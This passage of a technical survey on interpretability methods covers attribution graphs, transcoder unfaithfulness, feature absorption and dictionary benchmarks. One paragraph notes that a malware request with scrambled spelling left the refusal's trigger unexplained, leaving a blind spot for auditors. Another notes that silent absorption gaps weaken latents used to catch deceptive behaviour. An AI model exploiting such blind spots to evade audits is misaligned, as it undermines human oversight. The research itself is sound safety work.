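The Anthropic team applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts that the team judged well explained.

Addition is one of the clearest examples. For "36+59=", the graph shows separate paths working in parallel. One path looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and the results combine to give 95. In a test of this account, setting the latents for "ends in 6" to the negative of their normal values made Haiku answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Doing the same to "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the account is good but not exact.

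In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware whose words were scrambled with odd spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The dictionary's training data probably contained little text like this. This is a serious gap for auditors, because people who want to misuse a model often write unusual prompts on purpose.

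Other gaps do not appear as error nodes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because it looks back for what followed "Aunt" before, but the graph shows only edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. Both scores would count those edges as explained because they start from a token, even though the graph leaves out how the model found that token.

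The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a latent marked the text after "(B)" as the correct choice, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Attention patterns depend on pairs of latents, one on the attending token and one on the token it attends to. If each token has 100 active latents, every pair of tokens has 10,000 pairs of latents. The researchers suggest that dictionaries fitted to the attention layers might make this manageable, and they consider attention one of the most important directions for further work.

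The graphs also omit inactive latents unless a researcher adds them. Haiku, for example, has latents that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and latents for familiar people and facts switch these off. Explaining a confident wrong answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" latents were inactive.

### Right outputs from a different mechanism

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output perfectly, leaving no error nodes, and still compute those outputs differently from the network. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. It was less of a concern for sparse autoencoders, which only describe activations, whereas a transcoder is meant to model how the network computes one activation from another.

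Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example. The network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs found these same units. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. In the repeated example, which he calls p, the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that recognises the whole pattern and writes out the whole answer:

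output = p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, this latent gives exactly the right output on p. It is inactive when only two of the three inputs are active, because no input exceeds 1. Training favours this arrangement because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three. But the network doesn't treat p specially, so someone who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised p, when only the transcoder had.

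Olah found that such latents appeared when the example was repeated often enough and the sparsity penalty was strong enough. He also tried penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On p, each of the true network's outputs depends on one input, but the memorising latent makes each depend on all three. The penalty removed the memorising latent, though it left some of the others slightly off.

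Olah calls the note very preliminary. He expects that matching the Jacobian perfectly would be wrong in a real model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good description should ignore.

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to depart from the network, since an early latent can write a later layer's output directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post that grew into a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, shows this in a two-layer network with weights set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

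(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is +1. Four first-layer neurons detect the ways each XOR can be true, and one second-layer neuron adds up their outputs and fires if both XORs are true. After training on all 16 possible inputs, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents ever fired. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table, responding to whole combinations of inputs and writing the final answer directly. Cutting the link between the two layers breaks the network, so it depends on the second step, which is missing from the transcoder's graph. Both of the graph's scores would still be 1, because there is no reconstruction error.

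The training objective favours this outcome because an active latent can write to another layer with little added penalty. If a latent writes to one layer with length 1 and starts writing to a second with the same length, the combined length used in the penalty rises from 1 to about 1.41, not to 2. In a TopK transcoder, the second write adds no penalty. A separate latent at the second layer would add more to the penalty, or in a TopK transcoder would take up another of the limited number of active latents.

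The evidence from real models is indirect. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from layers 0 and 1 when a cross-layer transcoder was used, but it was spread evenly across layers when per-layer transcoders were used. Different groups trained the two Gemma dictionaries, so other differences between them may partly explain this result.

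A commenter on the post objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example, which should be easy to find with inputs other than +1 and −1. One of the researchers agreed that this test would be useful but argued that two different circuits could agree on every input. The commenter's standard seems more useful for an auditor who wants to predict behaviour, but it is not enough for one who wants to know whether a model works through the steps of an argument, because a transcoder that turns several steps into a lookup would hide those steps.

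This result changes how to interpret the 18-layer comparison. Some of the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths may come from merging repeated copies of a feature and others from skipping intermediate steps, and both raise the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues recognized the risk of skipping steps. In the capital-city example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not.

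They tested faithfulness by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the difference between them grew over further layers. Replacement models with larger dictionaries matched the original slightly less closely, although their replacement scores were higher. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first. These results are encouraging for short steps but are weaker evidence for long chains, which the replacement score is meant to measure.

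Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from the weakest, that it is present in the activations, to the strongest, that it explains the network's computation. They hold that the strongest claims need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. The replacement and completeness scores involve no intervention, so by that standard they can't establish that a graph shows the network's own mechanism.

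### Replacing several layers at once

The scores also avoid accumulating errors, because the error nodes restore the true activation at every layer before the next layer uses it. Without these nodes, small errors can push the activations in later layers outside the range that their dictionaries were trained on.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured this with sparse autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-1.4B's residual stream. They compared two ways of replacing all four. In teacher-forced replacement, each autoencoder receives the activation from an undisturbed run of the model, so it never sees the others' mistakes. In sequential replacement, each receives whatever the earlier replacements produced. They also defined a measure called overinteraction:

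overinteraction = rise in loss from replacing all the layers together − sum of the rises from replacing each one alone

Suppose replacing one layer raises the loss by 0.5, replacing another raises it by 0.4, and replacing both raises it by 0.6. Overinteraction is then 0.6 − (0.5 + 0.4), or −0.3. A value near zero means tests on single layers predict the joint result well.

Ordinary autoencoders had large negative overinteraction, especially with few active latents, so replacing the layers together did less damage than the sum of the damage in the separate tests. One likely reason is that neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so two dictionaries can lose the same information and the separate tests count that loss twice. Replacing the layers together can still do damage, but the total can't be calculated by adding up published single-layer scores.

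Poduval and colleagues' remedy is to predict each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer with a linear map, and to train the later dictionary only on what the map fails to predict:

r₂ = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations at the two layers, A and c are the fitted map, and r₂ is what the later dictionary has to reconstruct. The reconstruction of h₂ is the map applied to the earlier layer's reconstruction, plus the later dictionary's output.

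These residualised dictionaries explained less of the activations' variance than the ordinary ones (78 to 86%, compared with 82 to 90%), but gave a lower loss at every sparsity level in the teacher-forced test. With 320 active latents per layer, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model. In sequential replacement, the ordinary dictionaries did better when few latents were active, and the residualised ones did better with 160 or 320. The residualised dictionaries' overinteraction was also much closer to zero with 80 or more active latents.

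Part of the gain may come from using more latents for each layer. Because the map carries earlier reconstructions forward, a latent at the first layer also contributes to later ones, much as in a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues suggested that linear maps shared by all latents might capture most of the benefit of writing across layers. The caution about skipped steps applies here too, because if a later layer computes something that the map can also predict from the earlier layer, the reconstruction attributes it to the earlier latents.

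## Tests where the true features are known

Most of the measures so far compare a dictionary with a network's activations or outputs, because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Researchers can know the true features if they build artificial activations from directions they chose, or train a network on a game whose rules fix what it has to track. In these tests, dictionaries that leave little or nothing unexplained often fail to find the true features.

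### A perfect reconstruction with a wrong latent

Some features imply others. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" is active only when a feature for "starts with S" is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. They show that a sparsity penalty pushes a dictionary to merge the parent into the child's latent, and they call this effect feature absorption.

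Their proof uses a parent direction f₁ and a child direction f₂, at right angles, each with length 1 and strength 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how far absorption has gone:

- The parent's latent has the value z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂) · x) and writes the direction f₁.
- The child's latent has the value z₂ = ReLU(f₂ · x) and writes the direction f₂ + δf₁.

Suppose 30% of inputs contain the parent alone and 20% contain both.

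| Input | Share of inputs | z₁ | z₂ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 30% | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | 20% | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ |
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the remainder is always zero. The average L1 penalty is 0.2(2 − δ) + 0.3, which falls from 0.7 without absorption (δ = 0) to 0.5 with full absorption (δ = 1), so training favours full absorption. At that point the parent's latent does not activate on any input that contains both features, and labelling it "parent" would be wrong for 40% of the inputs in which the parent is present.

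The proof lets the child's direction grow longer as it takes in the parent's, which exaggerates how much absorption reduces the penalty. Many dictionaries fix every direction at length 1. The child's latent would then need a value of √2 at full absorption, and the penalty would still fall, but only from 0.7 to about 0.58.

Other sparsity rules also favor absorption, because full absorption uses one active latent where two would otherwise be needed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK dictionary, which has no L1 penalty and keeps the largest latent values across a batch of tokens. When they varied the parent's strength, its latent fired weakly on the shared inputs instead of stopping altogether. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent.

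### The latent that misses "short"

The team then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using a task in which the model names the first letter of a word. A Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1.) But this latent does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

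The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it supplies a similar amount of the S signal. Deleting it affected the model's answer far more than deleting any other latent. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, deleting it had no significant effect.

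The remainder stayed in place throughout these tests, so its loss cannot explain the result. The reconstruction contained the S information, but under a label that doesn't mention it.

The absorption rate measures how common this is. Among words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly, it is the fraction for which every latent for that letter is inactive and a single other latent, slightly aligned with the probe, supplies the first-letter information instead. The rate was above zero in every dictionary tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for two other models, and it rose with width and sparsity. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces its reconstruction error but makes this failure more common.

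The rate probably understates the problem because it leaves out cases where several latents share the parent's signal or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token. Chanin and colleagues point out that silent gaps matter most when someone relies on a latent to catch bias or deceptive behaviour. Reconstruction scores would not reveal them.

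### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller dictionaries made of its first m latents, for several values of m. Each of them has to rebuild the activation on its own, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

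loss = Σ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m latents)‖²

A small dictionary cannot rely on specialised latents that come later in the list, so its general latents have to keep firing. Suppose the smallest dictionary in the two-feature example contains only the parent's latent. On an input with both features, its squared error is 1 + δ², where the missing child contributes 1 and the missing part of the parent contributes δ². Absorption now adds 0.2δ² to the average reconstruction error and subtracts 0.2λδ from the average L1 penalty, where λ is the penalty's weight. The total is lowest at δ = λ/2, so absorption stays small unless λ is large.

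This argument assumes that the first latent points along the parent. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption, includes a similar condition in its own version of the argument. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold. If only the smallest dictionary's error mattered, the best single direction in the example would lean about 27 degrees from the parent towards the child, because the child is present in 40% of the inputs that contain the parent. Nesting could then replace a latent that has gaps with one that mixes two features.

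In a toy model with a tree of features, the parent latents of an ordinary dictionary stopped firing whenever a child was active, while those of a nested dictionary kept firing. The same gaps appeared in ordinary dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

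For Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents per token, nested dictionaries had much lower absorption rates than the alternatives but left slightly more variance unexplained. Choosing the dictionaries with the least unexplained variance would therefore have favored those with more absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting requires more computation and does not ensure that separate training runs produce the same latents.

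### Chess and Othello boards

Absorption tests check one property at a time. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two eight-layer language models for which the researchers could list hundreds of properties. One model was trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. Neither was given board positions, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position of the pieces from both models' activations. For chess, the researchers tested 768 properties such as "there is a knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

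They scored more than 500 dictionaries for each game in two ways. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each property and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they collected every latent whose firing correctly indicates some property at least 95% of the time. They then used these latents to fill in the boards of 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the best scores.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
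|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Coverage can be low while reconstruction is high if several latents share a property. Suppose four latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different quarter of the positions that have one, and never fire without one. Each has an F1 of 0.4, but together they detect the knight every time. A coverage of 0.48 means that few properties have a single latent that detects them reliably, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a property by watching one latent. It therefore does not mean that the dictionary lacks half of the information about the board.

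The gap between 0.85 and 0.98 suggests that some information about the chess board is also missing from the dictionary's reliable latents. It may be in the remainder, or spread over latents that are individually less reliable. The researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so the probes' scores show what the activations contain, not what an unsupervised method should achieve.

Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the ordinary measures, sparsity and loss recovered, but the larger ones did better on both board measures. The main weakness of the method is that the researchers chose the board properties, and the network may use different ones. Many latents, for example, tracked "my king" rather than "the white king", so the team used only activations from just before White's moves.

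### Synthetic features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether dictionaries could recover known features from synthetic activations. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of dictionary, each with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active, so errors in these settings could not explain a failure to recover the features.

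When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance. The BatchTopK dictionary found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions, counting a direction as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The TopK dictionary found 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to recover the features. The other dictionaries learned different directions that still reconstructed much of the data. The researchers suggest that TopK's fixed limit on active latents in each example leaves less room for such alternatives.

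Another test used features with widely varying frequencies, which is more realistic. All four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The researchers repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with hierarchies and correlations among its features. They scored each dictionary by the average cosine similarity between each true feature direction and its closest latent. A TopK dictionary with 20 active latents explained 90% of the variance and scored 0.64. A BatchTopK dictionary with 100 active latents explained 89% and scored 0.49. Two dictionaries can therefore leave nearly the same amount of variance unexplained but differ a good deal in how well they match the true features.

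The Matryoshka dictionaries scored lowest of the four kinds, 0.31 and 0.38, although nesting was meant for features that form hierarchies. But this score depends only on directions, not on when a latent fires. In the two-feature example, the parent's latent writes exactly the parent's direction even at full absorption, so it would get a perfect cosine while missing 40% of the parent's cases. The two results on nesting do not contradict each other because they measure different failures.

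The main experiment omits structure that real networks have, since its features occur independently and their directions are random. The researchers argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. That seems likely for hierarchies, given absorption, but training can also arrange a network's directions to reduce interference, as it did in the toy models of superposition, and this might make some features easier to find. The experiment shows that a dictionary can explain two-thirds of the variance and contain almost none of the true features, but not how often this happens in language models.

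### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* extends the comparison to real activations, using partly random dictionaries. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents per token.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
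| Directions kept close to a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how well a single latent predicts a property of a text, such as its language or topic. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

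The second row is less of a random control than it seems. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point, but they can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The researchers correctly calculate that these directions have essentially no chance of closely matching a given feature, but a partial match of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning.

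The fully frozen directions are a better control, and they do clearly worse on explained variance and editing. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper's claim that the random baselines "match" trained dictionaries is therefore too strong, but it is right that passing these tests is not enough to show that a dictionary found real features. The evidence for this is strongest in sparse probing, where random directions scored 0.69 and trained ones 0.72. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any topic by chance.

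TopK dictionaries gave a similar pattern on Gemma, but it doesn't follow that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of that simple setup, as the researchers infer. If the tests can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, they also can't show whether TopK learned better directions than the other methods.

Trained dictionaries do outperform random ones on more demanding tasks. Frozen directions did much worse than trained ones when Makelov and colleagues edited names in a known GPT-2 circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity on tasks that require matching corresponding items. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On three biomedical tasks, the trained dictionary led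 by 0.10 to 0.13, and the random one did worse than the original dense vectors.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another control is to train the dictionary normally, but on a randomised network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each dictionary, then tested how well each description identified the tokens on which its latent fired.

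The descriptions worked about as well for the randomised networks as for the trained ones. They worked much worse for a control in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, so the network's input held no consistent information about the text. A high interpretability score therefore does not show that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the sparse structure is already in the text. If each token's vector is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the features' directions, but the result is still a sum of the same few features. A dictionary can then find latents for particular words in a network that has learned nothing, and a description such as "fires on the word *river*" will be accurate.

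In the randomised networks, latents tended to fire on only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

The chess and Othello scores collapsed on untrained networks, while the interpretability scores did not, partly because the positions of the pieces depend on the whole sequence of moves. A latent that responds only to the current token therefore carries little information about the board. Othello coverage fell to 0.27, a smaller drop than for chess, perhaps because each Othello token names a square. Tests of properties that the network has to compute are therefore better controls than tests of properties that can be identified from a single word.

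### How reliable the benchmarks are

SAEBench, the standard collection of dictionary tests, supplies many of the scores in these comparisons. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures. He ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two scores from single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

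| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher deletes the latents tied to it. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents tied to one class and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse by more than the others do. The smallest reliable difference in the targeted probe perturbation score is nearly as large as the score itself.

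In the random-direction results, trained directions scored 0.72 on sparse probing and frozen ones scored 0.69. That gap is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin's estimate requires for comparing single runs. Averaging over three training runs reduces the noise, but the remaining noise can still make a trained dictionary and a random one look more alike than they are.

Chanin also trained four different dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. When the two deletion tests used 500 latents, their scores fell over training, as if training made the dictionaries worse. He then trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench, where he could compare each score with how well the dictionary matched the true features. When spurious correlation removal deleted many latents, its score became negatively correlated with true quality. He recommends using neither deletion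 test.

For someone designing dictionaries, the harder question is whether the tests can separate similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation between runs, and four of those seven were reconstruction scores. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best in each set of training runs. So reconstruction error is the most repeatable way to compare dictionaries, but in the synthetic experiments it was a poor guide to whether a dictionary had found the true features.

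The most reliable of the other measures was the version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Chanin attributes this reliability to the larger number of datasets and more careful probe fitting, which suggests that the remaining tests could be improved in the same way.

The audit weakens part of the case for nested dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues cite lower absorption and better results on removing chosen concepts, but SAEBench measures concept removal with the two deletion tests. The evidence on absorption doesn't depend on those tests. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not to rate a dictionary's overall quality, so how much it varies between runs is still an open question.

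## Comparing effective dimensions in constrained and unconstrained networks

An effective dimension estimates how many directions or features a representation uses, which may be far from its number of neurons. Researchers can compare effective dimensions in two networks trained to the same loss on the same data, one with a constraint that pushes each unit towards a single meaning and one without. If the constraint makes the computation simpler, the constrained network should represent fewer things, so its effective dimension should be lower. If the constraint only moves the complexity, the effective dimension should be lower at the constrained layer and higher somewhere else, such as the residual stream, the attention layers or the activations after normalisation.

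This comparison would help settle the question SoLU left open of whether its readable neurons came with a simpler network or with features hidden behind the normalisation. Nobody appears to have published it for a full language model. Two measures could be used, and there are some partial comparisons in smaller networks.

### Counting directions

The participation ratio counts directions. A researcher collects activations, computes their covariance matrix and finds its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, each of which is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

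participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. Unequal variances lower it.

Because the denominator squares the eigenvalues, one large eigenvalue can dominate the ratio. If one direction holds 97% of the variance and thirty others share the remaining 3% equally, the ratio is 1 ÷ (0.97² + 30 × 0.001²), or about 1.06. Without the first direction, the ratio is 30.

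Massive activations often put language models in this situation. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ w₁². For the models that Delisle and Tan tested, this limit would be about 2 for the least affected and 1.002 for the most affected, whatever the other thousands of dimensions contained. A constraint that weakened the massive activations could therefore raise the ratio without adding any features. In the example with thirty other directions, cutting the first direction's share from 97% to 60% raises the ratio from 1.06 to 2.7.

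Even without a dominant direction, the participation ratio cannot exceed the number of neurons, because the covariance matrix has only one eigenvalue per neuron. Five features packed into a plane score at most 2, so the ratio cannot detect superposition. Rotating the activations also leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network whose features line up with its neurons gets the same score as one whose features have the same arrangement but lie across many neurons. A constraint that only lined features up with neurons would make the neurons easier to interpret without changing the ratio.

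### Counting features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that can exceed the number of neurons. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer, add up each latent's strength over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share pᵢ. The number of effective features F is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

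H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

F = e^H

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give H = 1.75 ln 2, or about 1.21, so F = e^H is about 3.4. The participation ratio's formula gives a lower value for the same shares, about 2.9, because squaring gives more weight to the largest share. The measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons, and a value above 1 means that the layer holds more effective features than neurons.

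F is better read as an index of how evenly activation is spread across the latents than as a literal count of neurons. Bereska and colleagues describe it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but four independent features need four perpendicular directions even when their unequal shares give an F of 3.4. The paper recommends using F to compare networks, not as an absolute count.

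Rare features barely affect F. Suppose a layer has 1,000 equally strong features, and training adds 1,000 rarer ones that together account for 1% of the total strength. This doubles the number of features but raises F only from 1,000 to about 1,058. This is a serious limitation for an auditor worried about a rare, dangerous feature.

F also depends on the dictionary. It excludes anything in the remainder, so a network with features that the dictionary could not find would score as simpler. Errors in the dictionary can also change F even when the network stays the same. In the earlier two-feature example of absorption, F rises from about 1.82 to 1.96 when the child's latent takes over the parent's signal.

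### Testing the count

Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. They varied how rare the features were across networks and calculated reference values from each network's weights. Estimates made through a dictionary of 40 latents correlated with these values at 0.94. The measure therefore ranks the networks well, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were double the reference value. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed when they applied it to the dictionary, returning 0.1 to 0.7 where the right values lay between 1 and 4.

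They then varied the dictionary while keeping the network fixed. The network had 64 hidden neurons and had learned to tell whether a chosen group of bits contained an odd number of ones. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing because the dictionary split features into ever finer pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Two counts are therefore comparable only if they come from the same dictionary settings.

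One of their experiments comes close to this comparison. It tests small transformers compiled from a program for reversing or sorting a short sequence alongside others trained on the same task from scratch. Both kinds had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, although the compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions. When the researchers compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than they had effective features, performance collapsed and F never rose above N. They suggest that superposition did not appear because these tasks use most of their features on every input.

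### What makes the count rise or fall

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut F by up to half in small networks trained on the bit task. It is known to make neurons more polysemantic, because a feature has to be spread over several neurons to survive. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this redundancy takes up capacity, so the network keeps fewer features. If so, polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls, and a constraint that improves one need not improve the other. But accuracy fell along with F, so F may have dropped partly because the networks had learned less.

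F can also fall as a network improves. In a network learning addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply when the network stopped memorising examples and began to get new ones right.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, most clearly shows the risk of measuring only one layer. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce superposition, because overlapping features give an attacker more to exploit. Bereska and colleagues found that the direction of the effect depended on the task and the network's size. F rose to as much as twice its starting value on image tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 neurons lost features and those with 512 gained them.

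In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the last layers gained up to four times as many. Someone measuring only the early layers would have concluded that the training had simplified the network. When the researchers narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the last layers disappeared.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability to attack in toy networks. This is compatible with the ResNet result. The toy networks differed in how rare their features were, which changes both superposition and vulnerability, while Bereska and colleagues changed the training without specifying how the network should become robust.

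The paper's only language model is Pythia-70M, which it analyzes using dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained by Marks and colleagues. MLP outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention. The count peaked at the second MLP layer, at 5,600 (from 21,000 active latents) according to the text but about 10,000 according to a chart. These are about 11 and 20 times the site's 512 dimensions. The paper doesn't compare Pythia-70M with a constrained model, and it mentions SoLU only as something that future work could test.

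### Toy networks with equal loss

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compared networks with equal loss, but they counted neurons rather than dimensions. Their inputs had 512 possible features, with about 8 present at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed each input to 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 hidden neurons had to recover the original 512 features. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

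Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so at least in this task, monosemanticity did not require a higher loss. In the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 features had one such neuron each and 5 had two. Starting every neuron with a negative bias, so that it activated only when its input was strong, also steered training towards these solutions. This worked about as well as penalising activity directly.

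Some polysemantic neurons always remained, about one for each input dimension (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128). Most of them responded to most features. In the 64-dimensional case, Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together compute something close to a linear projection, which passes about 0.09 to 0.16 of each feature's strength to the output. (A projection onto 64 of 512 dimensions passes 64 ÷ 512, or 0.125, on average.) The monosemantic neurons return zero for weak signals, because a weak signal is probably interference. But it may be a real feature, so the best guess is slightly above zero, and the projection supplies the difference.

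Cataloguing only the monosemantic neurons would therefore miss a dense computation that affects every output. It involves about 6% of the neurons and is simple enough to describe once someone looks for it.

The experiment also shows that a constraint on one layer can leave superposition in the adjacent layer unchanged. In every network, the 64 input numbers hold 512 features, or eight per dimension, however readable the hidden layer is. Jermyn and colleagues fixed the input in advance, so the networks could not change it. The residual stream plays a similar role in a transformer, but training can change how many features it holds.

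With 256 to 512 neurons, which is no more than one per feature, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse. Monosemantic neurons almost vanished once the average number of features present reached twice the number of inputs. Extra neurons also require more computation, and removing connections at random to reduce it raised the loss substantially.

### Networks that route or prune

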